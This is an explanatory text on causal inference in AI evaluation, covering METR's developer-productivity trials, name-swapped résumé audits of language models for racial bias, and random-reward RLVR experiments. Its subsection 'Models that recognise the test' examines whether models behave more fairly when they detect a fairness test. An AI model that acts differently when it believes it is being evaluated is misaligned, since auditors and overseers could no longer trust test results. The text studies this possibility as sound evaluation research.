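Two of the remaining problems could not have produced the slowdown. Rule-breaking makes the two groups more alike, so it could hide part of a speed-up but could not turn one into a slowdown. The choice of developers and tasks came before the random assignment, so it limits which developers and tasks the result applies to but does not create a false difference between the groups. Overuse, extra work and task order are still possible explanations. For example, if developers with AI wrote better tests or tidied up more code, they could have been slower and still have achieved as much per hour.

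The developers also knew which condition they were in, because there is no convincing placebo for a coding assistant. But they expected AI to help, so if that expectation biased the times they reported, it should have made the AI tasks look shorter. Such bias would therefore be a stronger objection to a 19% speed-up than to a slowdown.

The other eleven factors are possible reasons why AI slowed the developers down, so they do not compete with the claim that it did. Becker and colleagues found some evidence for five of them. Developers were too optimistic about AI and may have kept using it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, while the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the code and performed poorly on such large projects. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.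 These reasons matter for external validity, because a programmer who is new to a small project might well be faster with AI.

The evidence for what caused the slowdown is weaker than the evidence that it happened, because nobody assigned familiarity or project size at random and the subgroups were small. For example, only one developer appeared to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours, and that developer was roughly 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer said they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. This developer had been slower with AI, and including them reduced the estimated speed-up for experienced users to about zero.

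There is less evidence for the remaining six reasons. Waiting for AI took only about 4% of developers' time, and they mostly used the leading models at the time. Changes made with AI needed 15 minutes of further work after review, compared with 9 minutes for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The trial could not show whether more skilful use, or letting the models generate far more text before answering, would have given better results. Finally, some developers may have accepted slower work because it felt easier. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

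### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as AI agents such as Claude Code were spreading. An agent carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they distrusted them.

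| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means tasks took less time with AI. Some secondary accounts reverse the signs, perhaps because METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%". Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so even at face value the figures are compatible with no effect.

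The main problem was that more developers refused to do half their work without AI. METR (2026) found that between 30% and 50% of those who did take part were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

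Other problems arose after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers using agents often worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how much time the first task had taken. Some developers reported that the quality of the finished work differed depending on whether AI was allowed.

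### Selection before assignment and loss after it

Holding back tasks and abandoning them both remove data, but they do different kinds of damage. Suppose developers submit 70% of their tasks, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and hold back the other 30%, on which it would save 50%. The average saving over all their tasks is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 3.5% + 15% = 18.5%

A perfectly run trial would give an estimate of 5%. That estimate would be correct for the submitted tasks, because chance alone decided which of them the developers did with AI, but not for the developers' work as a whole.

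The gap can be larger if the tasks developers hold back are longer. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. Without AI, the 70 submitted tasks take two hours each and the other 30 take ten. AI then saves 7 of the 140 hours on the submitted tasks and 150 of the 300 hours on the rest, or about 36% of the total time.

Now suppose that developers submit every task, but abandon some after learning that they can't use AI. Suppose also that AI has no effect, and that each group has 50 tasks that take one hour and 50 that take five. The developers finish every task in the AI group, with an average of three hours. In the other group, they abandon 25 of the long tasks, and the average for the remaining 75 falls to 2.33 hours. AI then appears to make tasks take 29% longer, even though it has no effect. In terms of the selection-bias formula from the polio trial, holding tasks back changes which tasks the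 effect is averaged over, while abandoning them brings back the selection bias that random assignment had removed.

Comparing tasks by the condition they were assigned doesn't solve this, because an abandoned task has no completion time. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts helps if they abandon tasks they expected to be long, but not if they abandon tasks that turn out to be harder than they expected.

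METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the time AI saves. That depends on whether AI would have saved more time on the missing tasks than on the ones in the trial, and the main evidence is that developers expected it to. Developers in the first trial also expected AI to save time, but it slowed them down. Their continued use of Cursor shows that people can want a tool even when it doesn't save them time.

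*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) offers some support for METR's view. TFD, a pseudonymous blogger, reanalysed the data and found a time saving of 6% over the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD tried several cut-offs and chose one that made this difference larger, so it is only weak evidence. TFD also calculated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half the data was missing and would have resembled the most favourable results, but did not present this as a best guess.

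The change from +19% to −18% is not a good measure of how much AI improved between the trials either, because the pay and the tools had changed and only ten of the original 16 developers had come back. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless describes the new data as a sign that recent models "cause material acceleration". That may well be true, but the evidence for it comes more from interviews and the likely direction of the bias than from the measured times.

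### Threats that AI makes worse

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies Shadish and colleagues' four kinds of validity to trials like METR's, adds transparency as a fifth principle, and sets out 33 guidelines. Campbell and Stanley would have recognised many of the threats to validity it covers, but AI makes some of them harder to avoid.

Contamination means that members of the control group get the treatment anyway. It is more likely in AI trials than it was in the polio trial, because anyone can open a chatbot, while children in the placebo group could not easily get Salk's vaccine elsewhere. METR's first trial let developers use search engines on the no-AI tasks, although some search engines use AI internally. The guidelines recommend tracking what participants use, as METR did with its recordings.

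Model updates can change the treatment during a trial, sometimes without the researchers knowing. The estimated effect then covers a mixture of versions, much as the polio result covered several batches of vaccine. Researchers can avoid this by keeping to one version, but the result may soon be out of date. Developers in METR's first trial did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude 4 Opus came out, so the result can't establish the effect of newer models.

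Spillovers are a form of interference. A programmer with AI might share code or advice with a colleague in the control group and make AI look less useful than it is. The guidelines suggest randomly assigning whole teams where this is likely. In METR's trials, the same developer worked under both conditions, so something learned from AI on one task could have helped with the next. Assigning each developer to a single condition would prevent that, but some would then have to give up AI entirely, and METR expects that even more would refuse.

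The guidelines also name a rival explanation that is missing from METR's list of 21 factors. People who know they are in the control group sometimes work harder to prove that they can keep up. If the developers did this on their no-AI tasks, AI would have seemed to slow them down. The first trial doesn't clearly rule this out, although the developers believed that AI had made them faster, which suggests they weren't aware of any such effort.

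Under the guidelines, a new causal claim about AI needs a p-value below 0.005 to count as well supported. METR's first interval, +2% to +39%, corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.03. By that standard, the evidence for a slowdown is suggestive, and another trial of the same size could easily have failed to detect it.

METR has since tried a design that avoids the refusals, because participants never have to work without AI and can't hold back tasks. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares only two models on one task, so it doesn't measure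 how much either model helps compared with no AI.

### Inferring speed from the volume of code

Another option is to give up random assignment and work from company records. In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa did this with figures from Anthropic, whose contributors were merging eight times as much finished code into shared projects per day as in 2021–2024. From these figures, he concluded that the researchers' work as a whole had probably become more than twice as fast, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times.

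The simplest version of the calculation treats research output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning experiments and writing. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, code output grows by a factor M, and the rest stays the same, then total output grows by

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

This formula assumes a particular degree to which extra code can substitute for other work. Kwa varied that assumption over a wide range, and U stayed between 2.75 and 2.91, although the implied gain in coding productivity changed. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers must have shifted time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding enormously more productive to yield eight times the code. A smaller gain per hour is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers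 must then have spent more time coding.

The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa kept at 0.5 throughout while noting that a fuller analysis should vary it. If researchers had spent only a third of their time coding, the same formula would give exactly 2. The argument also needs several other assumptions:

- A line of code is worth as much as it was before AI.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits their research.
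- The people who count as contributors are comparable in the two periods.
- AI is responsible for the whole increase in code.

Kwa discusses the first three and finds longer code, barely useful code and poor use of time plausible as rival explanations. METR's first trial provides some evidence on length. Among ten of its developers, tasks done with AI had somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines as tasks done without it. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. In a version of the model where AI helps more with unimportant code, that corresponds to a speed-up of between 1.84 and 2.08 times. Kwa doubts that length explains much more than this, because Anthropic's output kept rising steeply after AI was already writing most of the code.

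Nate Rush, who helped lead both METR trials, agreed that a doubling was plausible but thought Kwa had relied too heavily on one measure. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. With that figure, the formula gives a speed-up of only about 1.6 times.

The last assumption gets the least attention, though it would have been Campbell and Stanley's first concern. Kwa's figure compares one company before and after a change, with no control group. Between 2021 and 2026, Anthropic could also have improved its other software tools or taken on projects that needed more code. Either would be an example of the threat Campbell and Stanley called "history".

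Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, made a better comparison, using 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared how firms changed around adoption with how others changed over the same period. This accounts for events that affected all the firms alike, but not for whatever led some to adopt earlier. AI raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain carried through to the firms' software output. When firms used AI agents, code review became a bottleneck because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* also describes research in which developers with AI wrote much more code but didn't release correspondingly more software. Writing eight times as much code may therefore produce much less than eight times as much useful software.

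METR later examined Anthropic more directly, using internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident it could rule out one rival explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Other scientists, whom Campbell relied on to propose and test rival explanations, can't use that evidence to do so.

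## Changing only the name on a job application: testing what a language model responds to

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) tested whether employers treated Black and White applicants differently. In 2001 and 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago newspapers with résumés from fictitious people. Surveys could not settle the question, because employers see things about applicants that researchers don't. Earlier researchers had sent matched pairs of actors to interviews, but two actors are never quite alike, and these actors knew the purpose of the study. With a résumé, a researcher can change the name and keep everything else the same. Such experiments are called correspondence audits.

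The economists took names from Massachusetts birth certificates, choosing ones that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that many people did not perceive as Black. For most adverts they picked four suitable résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each pair a Black-sounding name.

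Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. Because the names were assigned at random, other differences between the résumés could not plausibly explain a gap this large.

The experiment shows much less about any single employer. An employer who called Emily but not Lakisha had read two different résumés, and might have preferred Emily's whichever name was on it. The economists could hardly have sent one employer the same résumé under both names, because the employer would probably have noticed.

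### Giving one model both versions

A language model with no memory between requests can judge the same résumé under both names, so a researcher can observe both potential outcomes for one application. One pair of answers covers only one application and two names, and any difference may be due to chance, so an audit needs many applications and several names per group. With only one name per group, a model's unusual response to "Jamal" would look like an effect of race. If a request includes several candidates, or if not every application appears with every name, the researcher also has to balance which names go where.

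A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. Models usually choose each word partly at random. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero makes the software pick the most probable word every time, but small variations in computation can still change the output. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues therefore ran every prompt twice for *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which collected nearly a million résumé summaries from four models. Changing the name altered the wording slightly more than rerunning the prompt did.

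Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p whatever the name is. Its answers to the two versions will differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is 50% if p is 0.5 and 18% if p is 0.9. The name causes none of these differences. But they are equally likely to favour either name, so they cancel out on average. An audit that only counts how often the answer changes will mistake noise for bias, unless it also measures how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a test of six models acting as clinical agents, in which that rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

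### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models using 6,006 real job adverts in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. For each advert, they made up four candidates and wrote two versions of each, with the same education, work history, age and gender but different names. This gave 24,024 pairs. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to giving the candidate a phone interview. They set the temperature to zero.

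GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both versions the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White-sounding name, and in 443 it accepted only the Black-sounding name. Pairs with two matching answers add equally to both groups' totals, so the gap in acceptance rates depends only on the other pairs:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

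McNemar's test shows whether chance could plausibly produce such an uneven split. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 mismatched pairs would be like a coin toss, as each polio case was in the vaccine trial. With b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The four candidates for one advert are not independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole adverts to calculate a confidence interval, which runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

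This is very strong evidence that the names changed GPT-3.5-turbo's decisions. The two versions of each application were otherwise identical, and random variation in the output would not favour White-sounding names by more than two to one.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. It is larger than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found at Fortune 500 companies, but GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, while the employers in Boston and Chicago called back fewer than one in ten. A White-sounding name raised the chance of a callback by half in those cities, but raised GPT-3.5-turbo's acceptance rate by only about 2%. However, the model rejected candidates with Black-sounding names about a quarter more often than those with White-sounding names.

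None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results were no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. In the table of examples, a positive gap means the model favoured White-sounding names.

| Model | Release | Accepted only the White-sounding name | Accepted only the Black-sounding name | Gap (points) |
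|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 428 | 467 | −0.16 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |

GPT-oss-120b gave mismatched answers twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but its gap was close to zero. Its answers may have varied at random, or it may have responded to individual names in ways that cancelled out. Rerunning the same prompts would help distinguish these two explanations.

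### What caused the reversal

Gao and colleagues suggest that the gap reversed because of changes in alignment training, the further training that developers use to make a model behave as they want. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that names changed decisions, because it comes from comparing models rather than applications. There are only 14 models, and only one is from 2023. The 24,024 pairs make the estimate for each model precise, but they don't add models to the comparison.

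GPT-3.5-turbo also differs from the later models in size, design and the text it learned from, and any of these could have affected the gap. Like the later models, it had been through alignment training, so the comparison doesn't include a model without that training. The two Llama models in the table come from the same developer and appeared four months apart, but one has a large gap and the other has almost none.

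Gao and colleagues also point out that the gaps for race and gender tend to go together. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women. Alignment training could have shifted both gaps, but so could a change in the text used for training. A better test would start with several copies of one model, vary only the alignment training, and run the same audit on each.

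### An audit with checks on itself

An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five recent models. In each field, Vohra and Ravikiran paired each of 12 applications with each of 40 names. The models gave ratings from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four.

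They found no such reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. But an audit can also miss a real effect because it is too weak to detect it or because something else hides it, so they built in several checks.

The main worry with the rankings was that a model might favour candidates for their qualifications or their place in the list, so Vohra and Ravikiran used a balanced design to keep both separate from race. In the illustration below, 1 is the strongest application and 4 is the weakest.

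| Request | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Each group appears once in every position and once at every level of quality. A model that ranked candidates only by quality would therefore give every group the same average rank, and so would a model that always preferred the first candidate.

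The balance was useful because being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest difference between demographic groups, although it isn't clear from the data which effect was really bigger. An audit that always listed White candidates first could have mistaken the advantage of being listed first for racial bias.

Another check used placebo bundles, which were rankings where the applications varied in quality as before but all four names were associated with the same race and gender. The researchers divided the names into made-up groups. Any difference the analysis found between those groups had to be a false alarm, so the placebo bundles showed how often false alarms occurred.

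To test for the opposite error, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis could detect them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, and one of 0.25 at 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The audit could therefore have missed effects as small as those in the charitable aid study.

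The strongest evidence against larger effects comes from equivalence tests. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a margin chosen in advance, whereas an ordinary significance test checks whether they rule out an effect of zero. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at the sizes of the effects in the charitable aid study, which were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. An effect passes if its whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

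In hiring, Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher than White-sounding ones, with a standard error of 0.023. The upper end of the interval is

0.047 + 1.645 × 0.023 ≈ 0.085

which is only just below 0.090. The first set of hiring rankings was too small to pass, so the researchers collected 12,000 more candidate rankings after seeing the result, and disclosed that they had done so. The larger sample limited any difference to 0.052 places. The rankings for lending and triage were not precise enough to rule out an effect of the published size.

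### How a gap of −0.32 became −0.01

Vohra and Ravikiran also repeated part of the hiring test with two rewordings of the rating instruction. Under the first rewording, Black-sounding names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White-sounding names (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.42). This gap was several times larger than any in the main test, so it looked as though a small change in wording had made the models biased.

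The real cause was how the researchers had paired names with applications. The main test had used all 480 pairs, but the repeat used only 120. The schedule that picked them moved through 12 applications and 40 names, which share a factor of 4. If a schedule like this cycles through both lists one step at a time, the first application gets names 1, 13, 25, 37, 9 and so on, but only 10 of the 40 names in total. Each application therefore got a restricted set of names, and the Black-sounding names ended up on weaker applications.

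The original ratings confirmed this. Under the original wording, the applications that now carried Black-sounding names had averaged 2.96 and those that now carried White-sounding names 3.39, so the gap existed before the instruction changed. In the main test, where every application appeared with every name, the average was 3.18 for both groups of names.

The researchers then compared the same applications under the old and new wordings, and the estimated effect of the first rewording on the racial gap shrank to −0.01 (interval −0.07 to +0.06). They also reran the test with an equal number of names from each group on every application, and found a gap of +0.01. Nearly all of the −0.32 had been selection bias, even though the researchers controlled every word in the experiment.

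### Why the two audits may disagree

The two audits' results differ less than their headlines suggest. In the second audit, models rated Black-sounding names slightly higher in both hiring and lending. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for 36 comparisons, but both were in the same direction as the differences for most of the later models in the first audit.

Qwen3.5-397B is the only model in both audits. In the first, it accepted Black-sounding names 1.04 points more often. The second reports yes-or-no hiring decisions only as an average over five models. On that average, Black-sounding names did 0.2 points worse, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 0.2 points better. If Qwen3.5-397B still had a gap of 1.04 points and the other four models had none, the average would favour Black-sounding names by about 0.2 points, which is at the edge of that interval.

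The applications may also matter, because a name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the candidate is borderline. Gao and colleagues used four candidates for each of 6,006 adverts, so some were bound to be borderline. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 hiring applications, and perhaps few of them were borderline.

Gao and colleagues also included the employer's name and location, while the prompts in the second audit were minimal. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which adding realistic details produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. Running both sets of applications on the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the materials.

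Young and Matthews's audit of pain treatment looks more like the second audit. None of its 1,386 main comparisons across 24 model configurations remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients.

### Models that recognise the test

A model might behave more fairly when a prompt looks like a test of fairness. To check whether models recognized such prompts, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. When the four candidates' applications were identical except for race, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave all four the same rank every time.

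Those ties don't show that a model was hiding its preferences, because the models also gave tied ranks, and flagged a possible fairness test just as often, when identical candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is a reasonable answer for identical applications.

When the applications varied in quality, only 2% of the models' own descriptions mentioned a fairness test, and none did for single applications. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the models picked "fairness test" for 70% of the varied rankings, but also for 74% of the placebo bundles, which had no difference in race or gender. The list itself seems to have suggested the answer.

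These checks make it less likely that recognition explains the missing gaps, but they don't exclude it, because a model's description of a request may not reveal what influenced its decision. Recognition doesn't cast doubt on the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo, because the name still changed the decision. It matters more when an audit finds no gap and someone concludes that the model will treat real applicants equally.

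### Names and social class

A name can also suggest an applicant's social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each first name with the typical education of mothers of children with that name, and found little relationship. They also reasoned that if employers were using names to guess class, a good address should have helped applicants with Black-sounding names more than the others, but they found that it did not.

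A study can also vary race and class separately. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) describes a pilot study in which 96 California lawyers each received an email from a made-up client. The emails signalled race, gender and income in every combination. Lawyers answered 18 of the 48 emails with White-sounding names and 9 of the 48 with Black-sounding names. They answered 13 of the 48 from high-income clients and 14 of the 48 from low-income clients. In this small sample, income doesn't seem to explain the difference by race.

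*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested how language models respond to Chilean surnames linked to the upper class. When forced to guess, seven of eight models linked these surnames to high status more than they did common ones. But in decisions about otherwise identical applicants, five of the eight showed no difference larger than 0.10 standard deviations, and none of the others showed a clear and sizeable advantage. A model can therefore link a name to class without using that link in a decision. But this study used different names and newer models, so GPT-3.5-turbo may still have been responding partly to class.

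### Whether race can be a treatment

These audits change a name, but people usually draw conclusions from them about race, and some statisticians doubt that race can be a cause at all. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) discusses Holland's maxim, "no causation without manipulation". In Holland's view, a cause must be something the same unit could have received or not received. Race is an attribute, and a person with a different race would be a different unit.

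Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, replies that this argument rests on two false premises, and that racial discrimination can't be explained unless race is a cause. Another answer, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call the predominant view in causal inference, is that the treatment is a decision-maker's perception of race, rather than race itself. The unit is then the employer, who could have read either version of the résumé.

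Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, thinks audits manipulate a signal of race. He compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but an experimenter can change whether the catalogue lists a painting as genuine. This method works only if the signal normally tracks the trait it stands for, which is why the economists checked in Chicago whether their names signalled race. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how strongly their names signalled race to each model, so a weak signal could explain some of the cases where they found no gap.

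Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, thinks it is a mistake to treat race as something that can vary while everything else about a person stays the same, because race affects what those other characteristics mean. An employer may value a high school diploma differently depending on the applicant's race, since segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. Two résumés with the same diploma therefore differ in more than race. She accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination, but thinks they do so because most people agree that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment.

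Weinberger replies that she confuses two questions. Explaining what discrimination is and why it is wrong may require history and moral argument, but a researcher can still detect it by changing the signal and seeing whether the person is treated differently.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that both sides wrongly assume an effect of race must be measured with everything else held equal. A researcher could instead compare a typical Black applicant with a typical White one, and let schools and neighbourhoods differ as they do in society. Both comparisons are causal, but they measure different effects. In Leavitt's reanalysis of an experiment on political candidates, Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates when other traits varied with ethnicity, but not when those traits were the same.

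The same choice affects audits of language models. Keita and colleagues gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and every model's average salary estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. But the versions differed in descriptions such as "decisive" and "empathetic" as well as in names, titles and pronouns. In further tests on 300 résumés, the names, titles and pronouns accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

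Concluding that a name changed GPT-3.5-turbo's decisions doesn't require settling what race is. But a model that ignores names could still accept Black and White applicants at different rates if it responds to schools or addresses that differ between the groups, which an audit that changes only the name can't detect.

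## Language models trained on random rewards: what caused the higher scores

In the name audits, researchers could run one finished model twice on the same application. Claims about training are harder to test because the unit being compared is a whole training run. One common claim is that language models learn to reason when developers reward them for correct answers. In 2025, researchers gave rewards at random instead, and one popular model's maths scores rose almost as much as they did with rewards for correct answers.

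The method they tested is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, it now underpins most open reasoning models. The usual algorithm, GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key, and gives it a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
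3. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the words in above-average answers become more probable and the words in below-average answers become less probable.

The third step gives each answer an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If one answer in a group of four is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and the others get −0.58. If all four answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

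The algorithm usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, so it also uses a method called clipping to limit how far they can move the model. It divides a word's new probability by the probability the word had when the model wrote the answer. Once this ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm ignores the word's contribution to an update if it would move the ratio further out.

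Developers often measure the benefit of RLVR by testing the model before and after training. But training also gives the model practice with the question format and changes its habits, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects from the effect of the answer key.

### The random reward as a placebo

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several kinds of reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

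| Reward | Which answers get it | Score after training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the answer key | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the model's most common answer before training | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| One-shot | Correct answers to a single training question | 75.4% | 26.0 |
| Incorrect | Those that match the most common answer, on questions where it is wrong | 73.5% | 24.1 |
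| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by chance | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Format | Any that put the final answer in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 |

The random reward serves the same purpose as the placebo injection in the polio trial. Runs with random rewards use the same questions, algorithm and number of updates as runs with correct rewards, but they don't use the answer key. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a random reward carries no information about which answers are correct. Changing the answer key would not change the probability of any possible training run with random rewards.

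The gain from correct rewards therefore splits into two parts:

29.1 = 21.4 + 7.7

Only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained in training can come from the answer key. A researcher who compared the model before and after training would have attributed the whole gain to the key.

A random reward still changes the model's weights, unlike a placebo injection, which is inert. Shao and colleagues also tried giving every answer a reward of 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, and the score stayed the same. Rewarding answers with a probability of 0.001, 0.3 or 0.7 raised the score about as much as a probability of 0.5, though at different speeds.

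GRPO makes rewarded answers more probable and unrewarded answers less probable. Most of the model's answers were correct, so most of the random rewards went to correct answers, but most of the unrewarded answers were correct too. The two effects cancel out on average, so the high share of correct answers doesn't explain the higher scores.

The result cast doubt on new kinds of reward that researchers had proposed and tested on Qwen models. One-shot training, for example, raised scores by 26.0 points, only 4.6 points more than random rewards did. It had looked remarkable because a single question seemed to be enough to teach a model mathematics. Shao and colleagues retested this method and another that relies on majority votes. Both worked on Qwen models but mostly failed on Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Random rewards also left most of the Llama and OLMo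 models no better or made them worse.

These retests show that a large gain on a Qwen model is weak evidence for any particular reward, though they don't rule out that the new rewards contribute something. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control.

### Clipping and the habit of writing code

The random rewards were a placebo, yet they improved the model, and that improvement needs its own causal explanation. Shao and colleagues initially left the mechanism to future work, but their February 2026 revision attributes the gain to clipping.

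Random rewards push the probability of each word up and down. Clipping blocks pushes that would take the probability further outside a permitted range, but not pushes back towards it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, explain why this favours words that were already likely. A word with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 or fall to 0.4 before clipping acts, so clipping limits changes in both directions. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore blocks only downward pushes, and on average the word becomes more likely.

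If this is right, random rewards should strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. After training with random rewards, it did so in 95.6%. The model had been right in 60.9% of its answers with code and 28.0% of those without, so writing more code could have raised its score.

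That comparison has a selection problem, because the model may have been writing code for the easier questions. Shao and colleagues therefore made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, which fits the idea that writing code helps only some models.

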